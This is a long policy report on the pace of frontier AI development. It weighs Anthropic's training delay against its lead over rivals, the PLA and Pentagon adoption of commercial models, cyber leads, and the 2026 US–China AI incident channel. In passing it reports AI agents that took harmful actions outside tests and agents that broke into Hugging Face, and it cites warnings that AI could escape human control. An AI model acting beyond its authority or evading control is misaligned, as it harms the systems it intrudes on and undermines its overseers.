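The table compares the delay of at least six weeks (about 1.4 months) with several estimates of Anthropic's lead. The three-month figure for American rivals is an illustration of Amodei's "a few months".

| Lead | Length | Share that a six-week delay would use up |
|---|---|---|
| Over the nearest American rival | 3 months | 46% |
| Over Chinese models, Amodei's low figure | 6 months | 23% |
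| Over Chinese models, ChinaTalk's estimate including unreleased models | 9 months | 15% |
| Over Chinese models, Amodei's high figure | 12 months | 12% |

Anthropic could repeat the delay several times before a Chinese developer caught up, but perhaps only once or twice before OpenAI or Google did. American competitors therefore limit how long a single company can delay more than Chinese ones do. American developers as a group lead China, but any one of them that used that lead to slow down alone would lose ground to the others.

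These percentages are probably too high, because Anthropic could keep improving its existing models and preparing the next one while pretraining is delayed. The part of the delay spent on better security may also protect its lead by making the model harder for a rival to steal.

The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year would bring as much progress as 104 weeks at the old speed. Six weeks without any progress would reduce that to 92 weeks, so Anthropic would still be advancing far faster than it did in 2025.

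Outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when it has done enough. However, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently delayed a new base model by "more than a month" to protect it better against theft. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did change its schedule. The prospectus had already disclosed the delay, so the sacrifice announced in the November essay was not wholly new.

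Customers noticed little of the delay, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Investors did not treat it as a serious loss either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

The company gave up more when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But the delay was in release, and a company can use an unreleased model in its own research.

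OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some training in the summer, after their agents took harmful actions outside tests. Fortune reported that Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed those pauses but wrote that next time the companies should act "proactively", before anyone lost control of an AI system. According to Amodei, no particular incident prompted the November delay, so it was closer to what Roon had asked for.

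Leading developers will evidently spend weeks, sometimes months, on caution even with close rivals, but none has yet given up a whole generation of models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that market pressure would help determine how long the companies were willing to take.

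### Whether a lead would survive a slowdown

ChinaTalk argues that it is too pessimistic to assume, as many people do, that China would carry on at full speed and pass the United States if the United States slowed down. It bases this partly on how much Chinese developers learn from American models and partly on how compute relates to progress.

ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, this should be worth a lead of about 13 months. Distillation gives back about six and a half of them. Because each further step in capability takes several times more compute, American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose a much smaller share of their lead. If every halving costs the same amount of time, each one costs 3.25 months:

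| Share of American compute still used | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | none |

American developers could halve their compute and stay ahead on either assumption, but they might not if they cut it to a quarter. The calculation treats the lead as depending only on compute and distillation, so it is a rough guide to how much they could hold back without losing the lead.

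A limit on using AI to automate research could shrink the American lead more. METR thought that AI's help explained much of Anthropic's acceleration. If it explained all of the acceleration, and American developers returned to half their present speed without it, they would take a year to make the progress they now make in six months. A Chinese rival that kept up the current rate would make twelve months' worth of progress in that year, shrinking a nine-month lead to three months. The lead would shrink less if Chinese progress depends heavily on new American models, as the formula in the section on distillation shows.

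Amodei's proposed waiting period falls between these cases. If American companies produced two much stronger models a year and stopped all work on capabilities during each wait, they would lose four to six months a year. A lead of six to twelve months would then last one to three years against a rival that did not slow down. In practice the lead would last longer, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

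Release delays would set US developers back the least, and they would also leave Chinese developers with less to distil. According to ChinaTalk, they would probably preserve the true gap between US and Chinese AI and might widen it. They would have the most effect on programming agents, which Chinese developers seem to copy most successfully. Anthropic can hide Claude's reasoning, but customers can still see the code it writes and many of the actions it takes. However, delaying a release does not slow the development of more capable AI inside the company, which is what worried Amodei in September.

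### Whether a longer lead provokes China

The September essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan observes that the ministry treated a company executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy.

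Chinese commentators focused on the conflict between those requests and Amodei's third step. Xiang Ligang, the telecoms analyst, said Amodei accepts that he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Some American critics agreed that the essay was hostile. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of promoting an AI Cold War.

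*China Daily*, a state newspaper, called the proposal a coordinated attempt to "blunt China's AI advance" and objected that a safety framework without China could not be global. But it also wrote that China and the US should cooperate on risks neither can manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Chinese regulators have themselves warned that AI may go beyond human control.

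The more serious worry is that a large American lead could lead China to act before it was too late. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. After the release of R1, LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that both countries reaching transformative AI at about the same time would be safer because it would preserve the balance of power. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks an overwhelming advantage would deter aggression and make China more willing to negotiate.

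Neither side has much evidence, since no country has yet had an overwhelming lead in AI. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a follower that is far behind tends to wait, while a very hostile one that is close behind takes risks. A longer lead could therefore make China more cautious. But the policies that would lengthen it, such as chip controls, also make China more hostile, which could cancel out the benefit. China has so far responded to the September essay with criticism, not a new crash programme.

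### Slowing alone, with American rivals or with China

The three options differ in who would have to agree and in how anyone could check that they had kept their word:

| Who slows down | What it requires | How others could check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its own decision | Evaluators inside the company | American rivals a few months behind |
| All American frontier developers | A common standard and probably a law | Evaluators inside every company, with power to report | The lead over China |
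| American and Chinese developers | An agreement between governments | Monitoring that both countries trust | No accepted way to verify it |

**A delay by one company alone** is the only option that developers have already tried. It needs no law or negotiation, and it can begin at once. It suits delays of weeks, such as Anthropic's, or a company that has found a serious fault in its own model. Embedded evaluators could make such delays believable, and Anthropic has started working with some. However, thezvi reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

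A joint slowdown by American developers would ease the competitive pressure that most limits any single company's ability to slow down. It could last for months, as long as the United States stayed ahead of China. Such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government for waivers. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Both may be right, because companies can share safety standards now, but an agreement to develop products more slowly looks much more like a cartel.

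A law would solve that problem and would also bind unwilling developers. Amodei acknowledged that Congress might take too long, so he wanted voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a narrower version. The government would decide in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Past that point, it would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI. Adoption could then continue while development at the frontier slowed. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs, and they also want to extend the US lead over China to gain more time.

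A joint slowdown by American and Chinese developers is the only option that could provide Amodei's extra year or two regardless of the size of the American lead. It would also remove the objection that caution helps China, but it demands more than the other options. In June, Anthropic said that a credible slowdown would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. According to the July letter, the necessary tools do not exist. Inspectors would need to know what a developer was doing with its chips, and each country would fear that the inspectors might also learn its secrets.

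Fist and colleagues therefore want the government to pay for verification technology now, so that countries that distrust each other could later make an agreement. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks of this size. It proposes that the United Nations General Assembly start work on verification before the next major advance, drawing on decades of experience with arms control. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could build some trust but would not let either country check how fast the other was developing AI.

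## Military use of commercial AI models in both countries

Amodei warns that a Chinese lead in AI could give China military dominance. This assumes that armed forces can quickly put a better model to use. In both countries, civilian companies build the best models, and the military buys or downloads them. McFaul and Bresnick argue in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that slowing China's commercial developers would therefore also slow its military.

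China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, can install an open-weight model on an offline network without the developer's help or knowledge. The American military relies mainly on closed models, so it needs a contract with the developer, who may ask for conditions. Close competition between commercial developers can speed up military adoption in both countries, because better models come out more often and officers who want them can argue that the other side will have them soon.

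### Chinese tenders, trials and research papers

Most of the evidence about the PLA comes from notices on its public purchasing website. A notice shows that a unit wanted something, but not that a supplier delivered it or that it worked. The website also omits secret purchases.

The PLA was interested in AI well before DeepSeek released R1. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. According to a summary by the study's publisher, Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the PLA wanted AI for every domain of warfare, including systems to help officers choose targets. After R1, buyers began asking for DeepSeek by name. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of notices in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

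The website carries around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred DeepSeek notices would be one in 45,000. That count is too small to suggest that the whole PLA had switched to DeepSeek, even allowing for the fact that most military purchases have nothing to do with computing.

The table lists some of the better-documented cases. Several come from a November 2026 report by two US House committees, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises.

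| Date | Model | Purpose | Type of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Work on a military office network | Tender | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A range for practising cyberattacks | Tender | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek | Aircraft design | An engineer's public statement | Cheung and Lau |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, flight-path analysis, image comparison | Tender | McFaul and Bresnick |
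| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command system | Tender | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents offline | Request for comments | IANS |

Only the aircraft designers' case describes actual use, which was in office work. The engineer, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and purchasing records but could not establish whether all the products in them existed.

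The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

Chinese military research papers need even more caution. Cheung and Lau describe one that claims DeepSeek used 40% less energy in training than models like GPT-4, and another that claims it is an eighth of GPT-4's size, small enough for drones. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training energy or size, so the researchers must have been using estimates. Experts at a PLA artillery academy were more sceptical, considering R1 too large for small drones and finding that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. They also called V3 more compact than R1, which is puzzling because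 the two models have the same number of parameters.

American technology reaches the PLA by several routes. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips to run Alibaba's Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B". The latter is probably the version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on R1's outputs, so it may be partly American. Chinese military researchers have also used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026).

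Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, which is evidence against his claim. But many other requests required Chinese technology, and the records do not show how many American chips the PLA uses.

### The American push to adopt frontier models

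In December 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil. The service offers commercial language models to all three million of the department's military, civilian and contract staff, according to Breaking Defense (2026). A month later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published an AI strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects" in combat, intelligence and administration. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to run commercial models such as xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

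Hegseth's strategy also requires the department to deploy the newest frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. So if a rival's progress leads OpenAI to launch a model two months early, the military's deadline also comes two months earlier. Unless the developer gives the military early access, military testers have at most a month to find problems before deployment.

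Officials often justify the haste by citing unnamed adversaries. The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) opens with Trump's aim of global AI dominance, and Hegseth then writes of building on a lead over "our adversaries". The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* warns that adversaries "are investing heavily to erode our advantage". GovCIO Media presented Hegseth's strategy as partly a response to China's military build-up. The officials most likely mean China in each case, but these statements do not link the haste to any particular Chinese model.

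When Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he cited the lessons of Ukraine and recent advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command, led by a four-star officer, would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command like this needs approval from Congress, where support looks tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate his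 existing powers if Congress did not act.

Recent deliveries also suggest that China was not the most urgent reason. In 2026 the department sent more than 1,300 attack drones and 24,000 counter-drone systems to Central Command, which covers the Middle East, and it plans to supply the Indo-Pacific and Europe later, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). An earlier order by Hegseth points more clearly towards China. Defence Industry Europe's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launches directive to establish U.S. drone superiority* reports that he wrote that adversaries had "a head start" in small drones and gave Indo-Pacific units priority.

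### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from military contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

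The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The Pentagon was evidently willing to risk losing one of the best American models rather than accept its developer's conditions. That fits poorly with the idea that China is so close that the military needs every good model immediately. An official could reply that a slightly weaker model is better than one whose supplier might object during a war. Competition among American developers makes this choice easier, because the Pentagon can turn to companies such as xAI. A single developer therefore has little power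 to limit military use unless its rivals insist on similar limits.

DeepSeek cannot recall model weights that the PLA has already downloaded, so it could not limit how the PLA uses them.

### What a few months are worth in cyber operations

A lead of a few months could matter sooner in hacking than in most other military work, because hackers can use a new model without waiting for equipment to be manufactured. Anthropic considered one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release in April 2026. Defenders who get a model like this first can find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers have anything comparable, while an intelligence agency that gets it first can break into systems whose owners do not know about the flaws.

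The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. In September an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous to release. But five months is hardly less than six, and Epoch AI estimated the gap in October at six to seven months. The greater change was in who could use such a model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, whereas anyone could download Zhipu's model and, by the committees' account, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

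A simple calculation shows what each month is worth to defenders. Suppose they use the better model to repair a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems every month. After a lead of L months, when attackers get an equally good model, the share still exposed is:

Share still exposed = 0.8^L

| Lead | Systems still exposed |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 17% |
| 5 months | 33% |
| 2 months | 64% |

Losing the first three months of an eight-month lead exposes another 16% of systems, and losing the next three exposes another 31%. The repair rate behind these figures is invented, but at any steady rate the second loss exposes more systems than the first. A lead is also worth little if defenders cannot use the better model or are slow to make repairs.

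A spy who enters a network while their side leads in AI may remain there after the other side catches up. Attackers also do not always need the best model. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. Public reports cited by the committees attribute the attacks to a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek's models were well behind the frontier in CAISI's tests.

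### Whether near-equality deters or destabilises

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose a race to superintelligence, that the race could start a war, and that AI could escape human control. A government can count an enemy's aircraft and missiles, they argue, but it cannot count AI in the same way, and tests of AI are imprecise. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from weeks to eight months even for models that testers could examine. Two governments could therefore each believe that they would win a war, a mistake that is easier to make when they are nearly equal.

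AI could also leave less time for decisions in a crisis. A country that was losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision. Several governments have promised not to do this, and Trump and Xi have an understanding on human control of military decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt, however, that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit.

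Nuclear weapons could still deter both sides, as long as each could strike back after an attack. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, one of the sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods. Even if he is right, a government that expected to lose its deterrent might fire first in a crisis.

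A preventive attack on a rival that was pulling ahead is particularly plausible, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate others. The incentive can be written as an inequality. Attacking appears worthwhile if:

p × q × D > W

Here p is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain lasting dominance, q is the chance that an attack would prevent it, D is the harm of being dominated, and W is the expected harm from the war that might follow. Suppose D is 100 and an attack carries a one-in-five risk of an equally bad nuclear war, so W is 20. If p is 10% and q is 50%, pqD is 5, which is less than W, so attacking makes no sense. If p rises to 90%, pqD is 45, and a government that thought this way would attack.

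Most officials currently tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a strategic disadvantage.

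Sabotage would be less likely than an airstrike to start a war, but it might achieve less. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could deter any country from trying to dominate the others with AI. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied that mutual sabotage probably would not work. A developer can store copies of a model in several places, so damage to one data centre may only cause a delay. In the example above, lowering q from 50% to 20% reduces the left side to 18 even when p is 90%, and the attack no longer appears worthwhile.

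When the two countries are nearly equal, p is lower for both, which supports LawAI's view that reaching transformative AI together would be safer. This benefit lasts only while a lead of a few months makes a modest difference in ability, so self-improving AI could quickly end it.

Taiwan adds a more immediate danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed. Export controls may increase this danger, since a country that cannot legally buy those chips loses less if a war stops their production.

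The weakest part of the paper is its dependence on superintelligence, which Fearon says nobody can yet define constructively. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. But their argument about uncertainty does not depend on superintelligence, because governments can misjudge each other's strength with the AI they already have.

### From a better model to a stronger army

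The United States has the best AI models but is trying to catch up in drones. In June 2026 Hegseth wrote that the country "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale" while military drone production elsewhere soared, according to DefenseScoop. A better language model evidently does not make up for missing factories, suppliers or trained crews. China has strong drone manufacturers, but the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so its officers have little combat experience to help them judge an AI system's advice.

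Rendall and colleagues accept that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. Both take a long time compared with how long a lead in AI lasts. Hegseth allowed a year just to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command, as long as Amodei's highest estimate of the American lead. By the time an army had designed, bought and learned to use a weapon based on today's best model, its rival would probably have a model at least as good. A country that stayed ahead year after year could still give each generation of weapons somewhat better software. A lead of a few months is more useful in hacking, intelligence analysis and planning, where staff can start using a new model within weeks.

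## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 and the AI safety channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. American officials also reported an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. But the wider diplomacy may have affected the pace, because Trump's wish for good relations with Xi helped delay new American restrictions on chips.

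### Beijing in May

Trade dominated the first meeting. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, farm products, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The Chinese side gave AI more prominence. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, the leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House may have left this out because there was little to announce, as the governments did not formally establish the dialogue until September.

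American and Chinese officials had already held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both events came before DeepSeek released R1, so the alarm over a close Chinese competitor cannot explain why the governments first came together on AI.

### Washington in September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, prepared the September summit. Bessent focused on the incident channel. In July, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms, such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

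After Xi's visit from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced the channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, but they gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "AI Dialogue" and does not mention an agreement about the name. A Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the American wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

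Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference has little practical effect for now, but it would matter in a binding agreement. The Los Angeles Times reported that China claims to seek only specialised systems for industry and public services, not an all-powerful superintelligence. China could therefore argue that its models were exempt from a treaty that limited "superintelligence".

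The two leaders also described their aims differently. Xi said that the countries should learn from each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that they had not spent long on the subject. Trump's two descriptions of China's position are hard to reconcile.

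### How the incident channel would work

The channel is meant to stop an accident from turning into a conflict. According to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), if AI disrupted the network that controls a country's nuclear weapons, or carried out a military cyberattack, that country's government might have only minutes to work out whether its rival was responsible. If American agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into the control system of a Chinese power station, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion and explain how to shut the agents out.

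The governments have not settled most of the channel's details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that they have given no starting date and have not said which incidents would justify an alert or what information they would share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that by mid-November they had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

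Even a well-designed channel would depend on governments and developers being honest. A government that sends a warning admits that one of its developers has lost control of a system, and may reveal what that system can do. The government that receives the warning has to judge whether the reported accident was really an attack. Officials also can't report an incident that a developer has hidden from them.

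China's list of September outcomes includes a related promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts thought such steps could keep disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthrough.

### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. His agenda with He in Shenzhen included testing standards, safety protocols and the incident channel. The Los Angeles Times reported that their earlier talks had produced an agreement in principle to coordinate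 but few tangible results.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). But Fox News reported the same day that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. On 20 November Trump told reporters in Washington, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

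Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi's published remarks about human control were more general. The understanding probably constrains neither side much, since few commanders would want a machine to start a major operation without them. Because the limit on autonomy applies only to "major" actions, it also allows small autonomous drones, and perhaps many cyberattacks.

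### Rare earths and the price of good relations

China has a strong bargaining tool in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In May it promised to address American shortages of several, including yttrium and neodymium. In September the two countries were still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels".

China could also bargain with other minerals. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero warned that reimposing controls on rare earths would destroy the trade truce. Threatening controls is therefore more useful to China than imposing them would be.

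American officials insist that chip controls are not negotiable. Yet Trump's efforts to win over Xi, together with advisers who opposed a trade war, slowed the November rule on renting chips abroad. The Los Angeles Times reported that this gave China months to obtain American computing power through a loophole. Nobody has measured how much compute Chinese developers gained, or how much the fear of losing rare earths contributed to the rule's delay. That delay is still the most direct way the year's diplomacy is likely to have affected the pace of AI development, and it would have helped Chinese developers go faster.

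The Commerce Department issued the rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent's Treasury helped write it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so Bessent, the main American negotiator on AI safety, was also one of the main supporters of tighter controls. Xi went ahead with the meeting and gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. The restrictions evidently did not end the talks, though they may have made China less willing to offer major concessions.

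### Whether a close race helps agreement

Close competition gives both governments more reason to fear accidents. If only one country has AI agents that can break into well-protected networks, the other has little to report through an incident channel. Once both have such agents, either could cause an accident or suffer from one, so a warning system becomes useful to both.

A close race could also persuade governments that neither can win outright. A country gives up much less by accepting a limit if it expects a draw than if it expects to win. Fudenberg and Koh model a version of this argument, in which a leader races until its rival catches up and then both slow down. But Trump does not seem to expect a draw. He has said that whoever wins AI wins, and in November he said that the United States was leading "by quite a bit".

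The closeness of the race also makes each side more suspicious, because if the lead is only a few months, information about a rival's tests or a short delay in its work could help change who is ahead. American accusations of distillation and the alleged espionage around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, have added to the distrust. Bessent said keeping the American technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, though he described the military understanding as separate from the competition.

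Anthropic thinks a large American lead would make Chinese officials more willing to negotiate, but China objects to such a lead. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that fairness between the countries means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Beijing regards the chip controls as another American attempt to contain its rise. Chinese commentators apply similar reasoning to the United States. They explained the September talks by saying that Washington feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported.

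The meetings give some support to each view. China agreed to the incident channel while its developers were behind and short of chips, as Anthropic would predict. But Trump treated the American lead as a reason to reject a slowdown, so a larger lead might make China more willing to negotiate and the United States less willing.

The timing of Trump's change of tone in November suggests that accidents and other trouble at home made him more interested in guardrails, although he has not said so. Growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters had just shown their opposition to unlimited data-centre construction. The size of the lead seems a less likely explanation, because estimates of it had shown no clear trend during the year.

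### What a limit on AI development would need

The results of the three meetings affect how governments respond to AI and use it more than how fast developers build it:

| Result | What it could change | What it leaves unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | How governments react after an accident | Training and release of models |
| Exchange of testing practices | How developers look for dangers | Release of a model that does badly in the tests |
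| Human involvement in major military decisions | How armed forces use AI | Development of military and civilian AI |
| "Joint guardrails" | Unknown until the countries define them | Unknown |

These measures could still have indirect effects, for example if an alert frightened a government into restricting a model. The Washington Examiner reported that the Trump administration had already pressured Anthropic to disable access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. That pressure was on one company and concerned the use of finished models. The incident channel gives neither country a right to demand similar restrictions from the other.

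A limit on the pace of AI development would need a quantity that both countries could define and check, such as the compute used in a training run or the share of research that AI does by itself. Each government would need the legal power to stop its own developers. Inspectors would have to check what known data centres were doing and find hidden ones. The countries would also have to agree on how to respond to a breach. Chips would be another obstacle, because freezing each country's compute at its present level would lock in the American advantage that China objects to.

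A smaller lead would make checking harder. Suppose that an agreement halves the pace in both countries, but the follower secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a month on the leader every month, so the time it needs to draw level is:

Months of undetected cheating = lead in months ÷ 0.5

| Lead at the start | Cheating needed to draw level |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 12 months |
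| 3 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 2 months |

The United States could rely on inspectors who took a year to discover a violation if it had a nine-month lead, but not if it had a one-month lead. This is a better argument for Anthropic's position than the claim that a large lead makes China friendlier. But the lead would protect only the United States. If American developers cheated, China would fall further behind from the first month, so it would want quick and reliable inspections however large the lead was.

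The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The AI channel could similarly make later negotiations easier, but training runs are much harder to observe from outside than missile silos. If an agreement on AI also took nine years, developers might produce many generations of models before it was reached.

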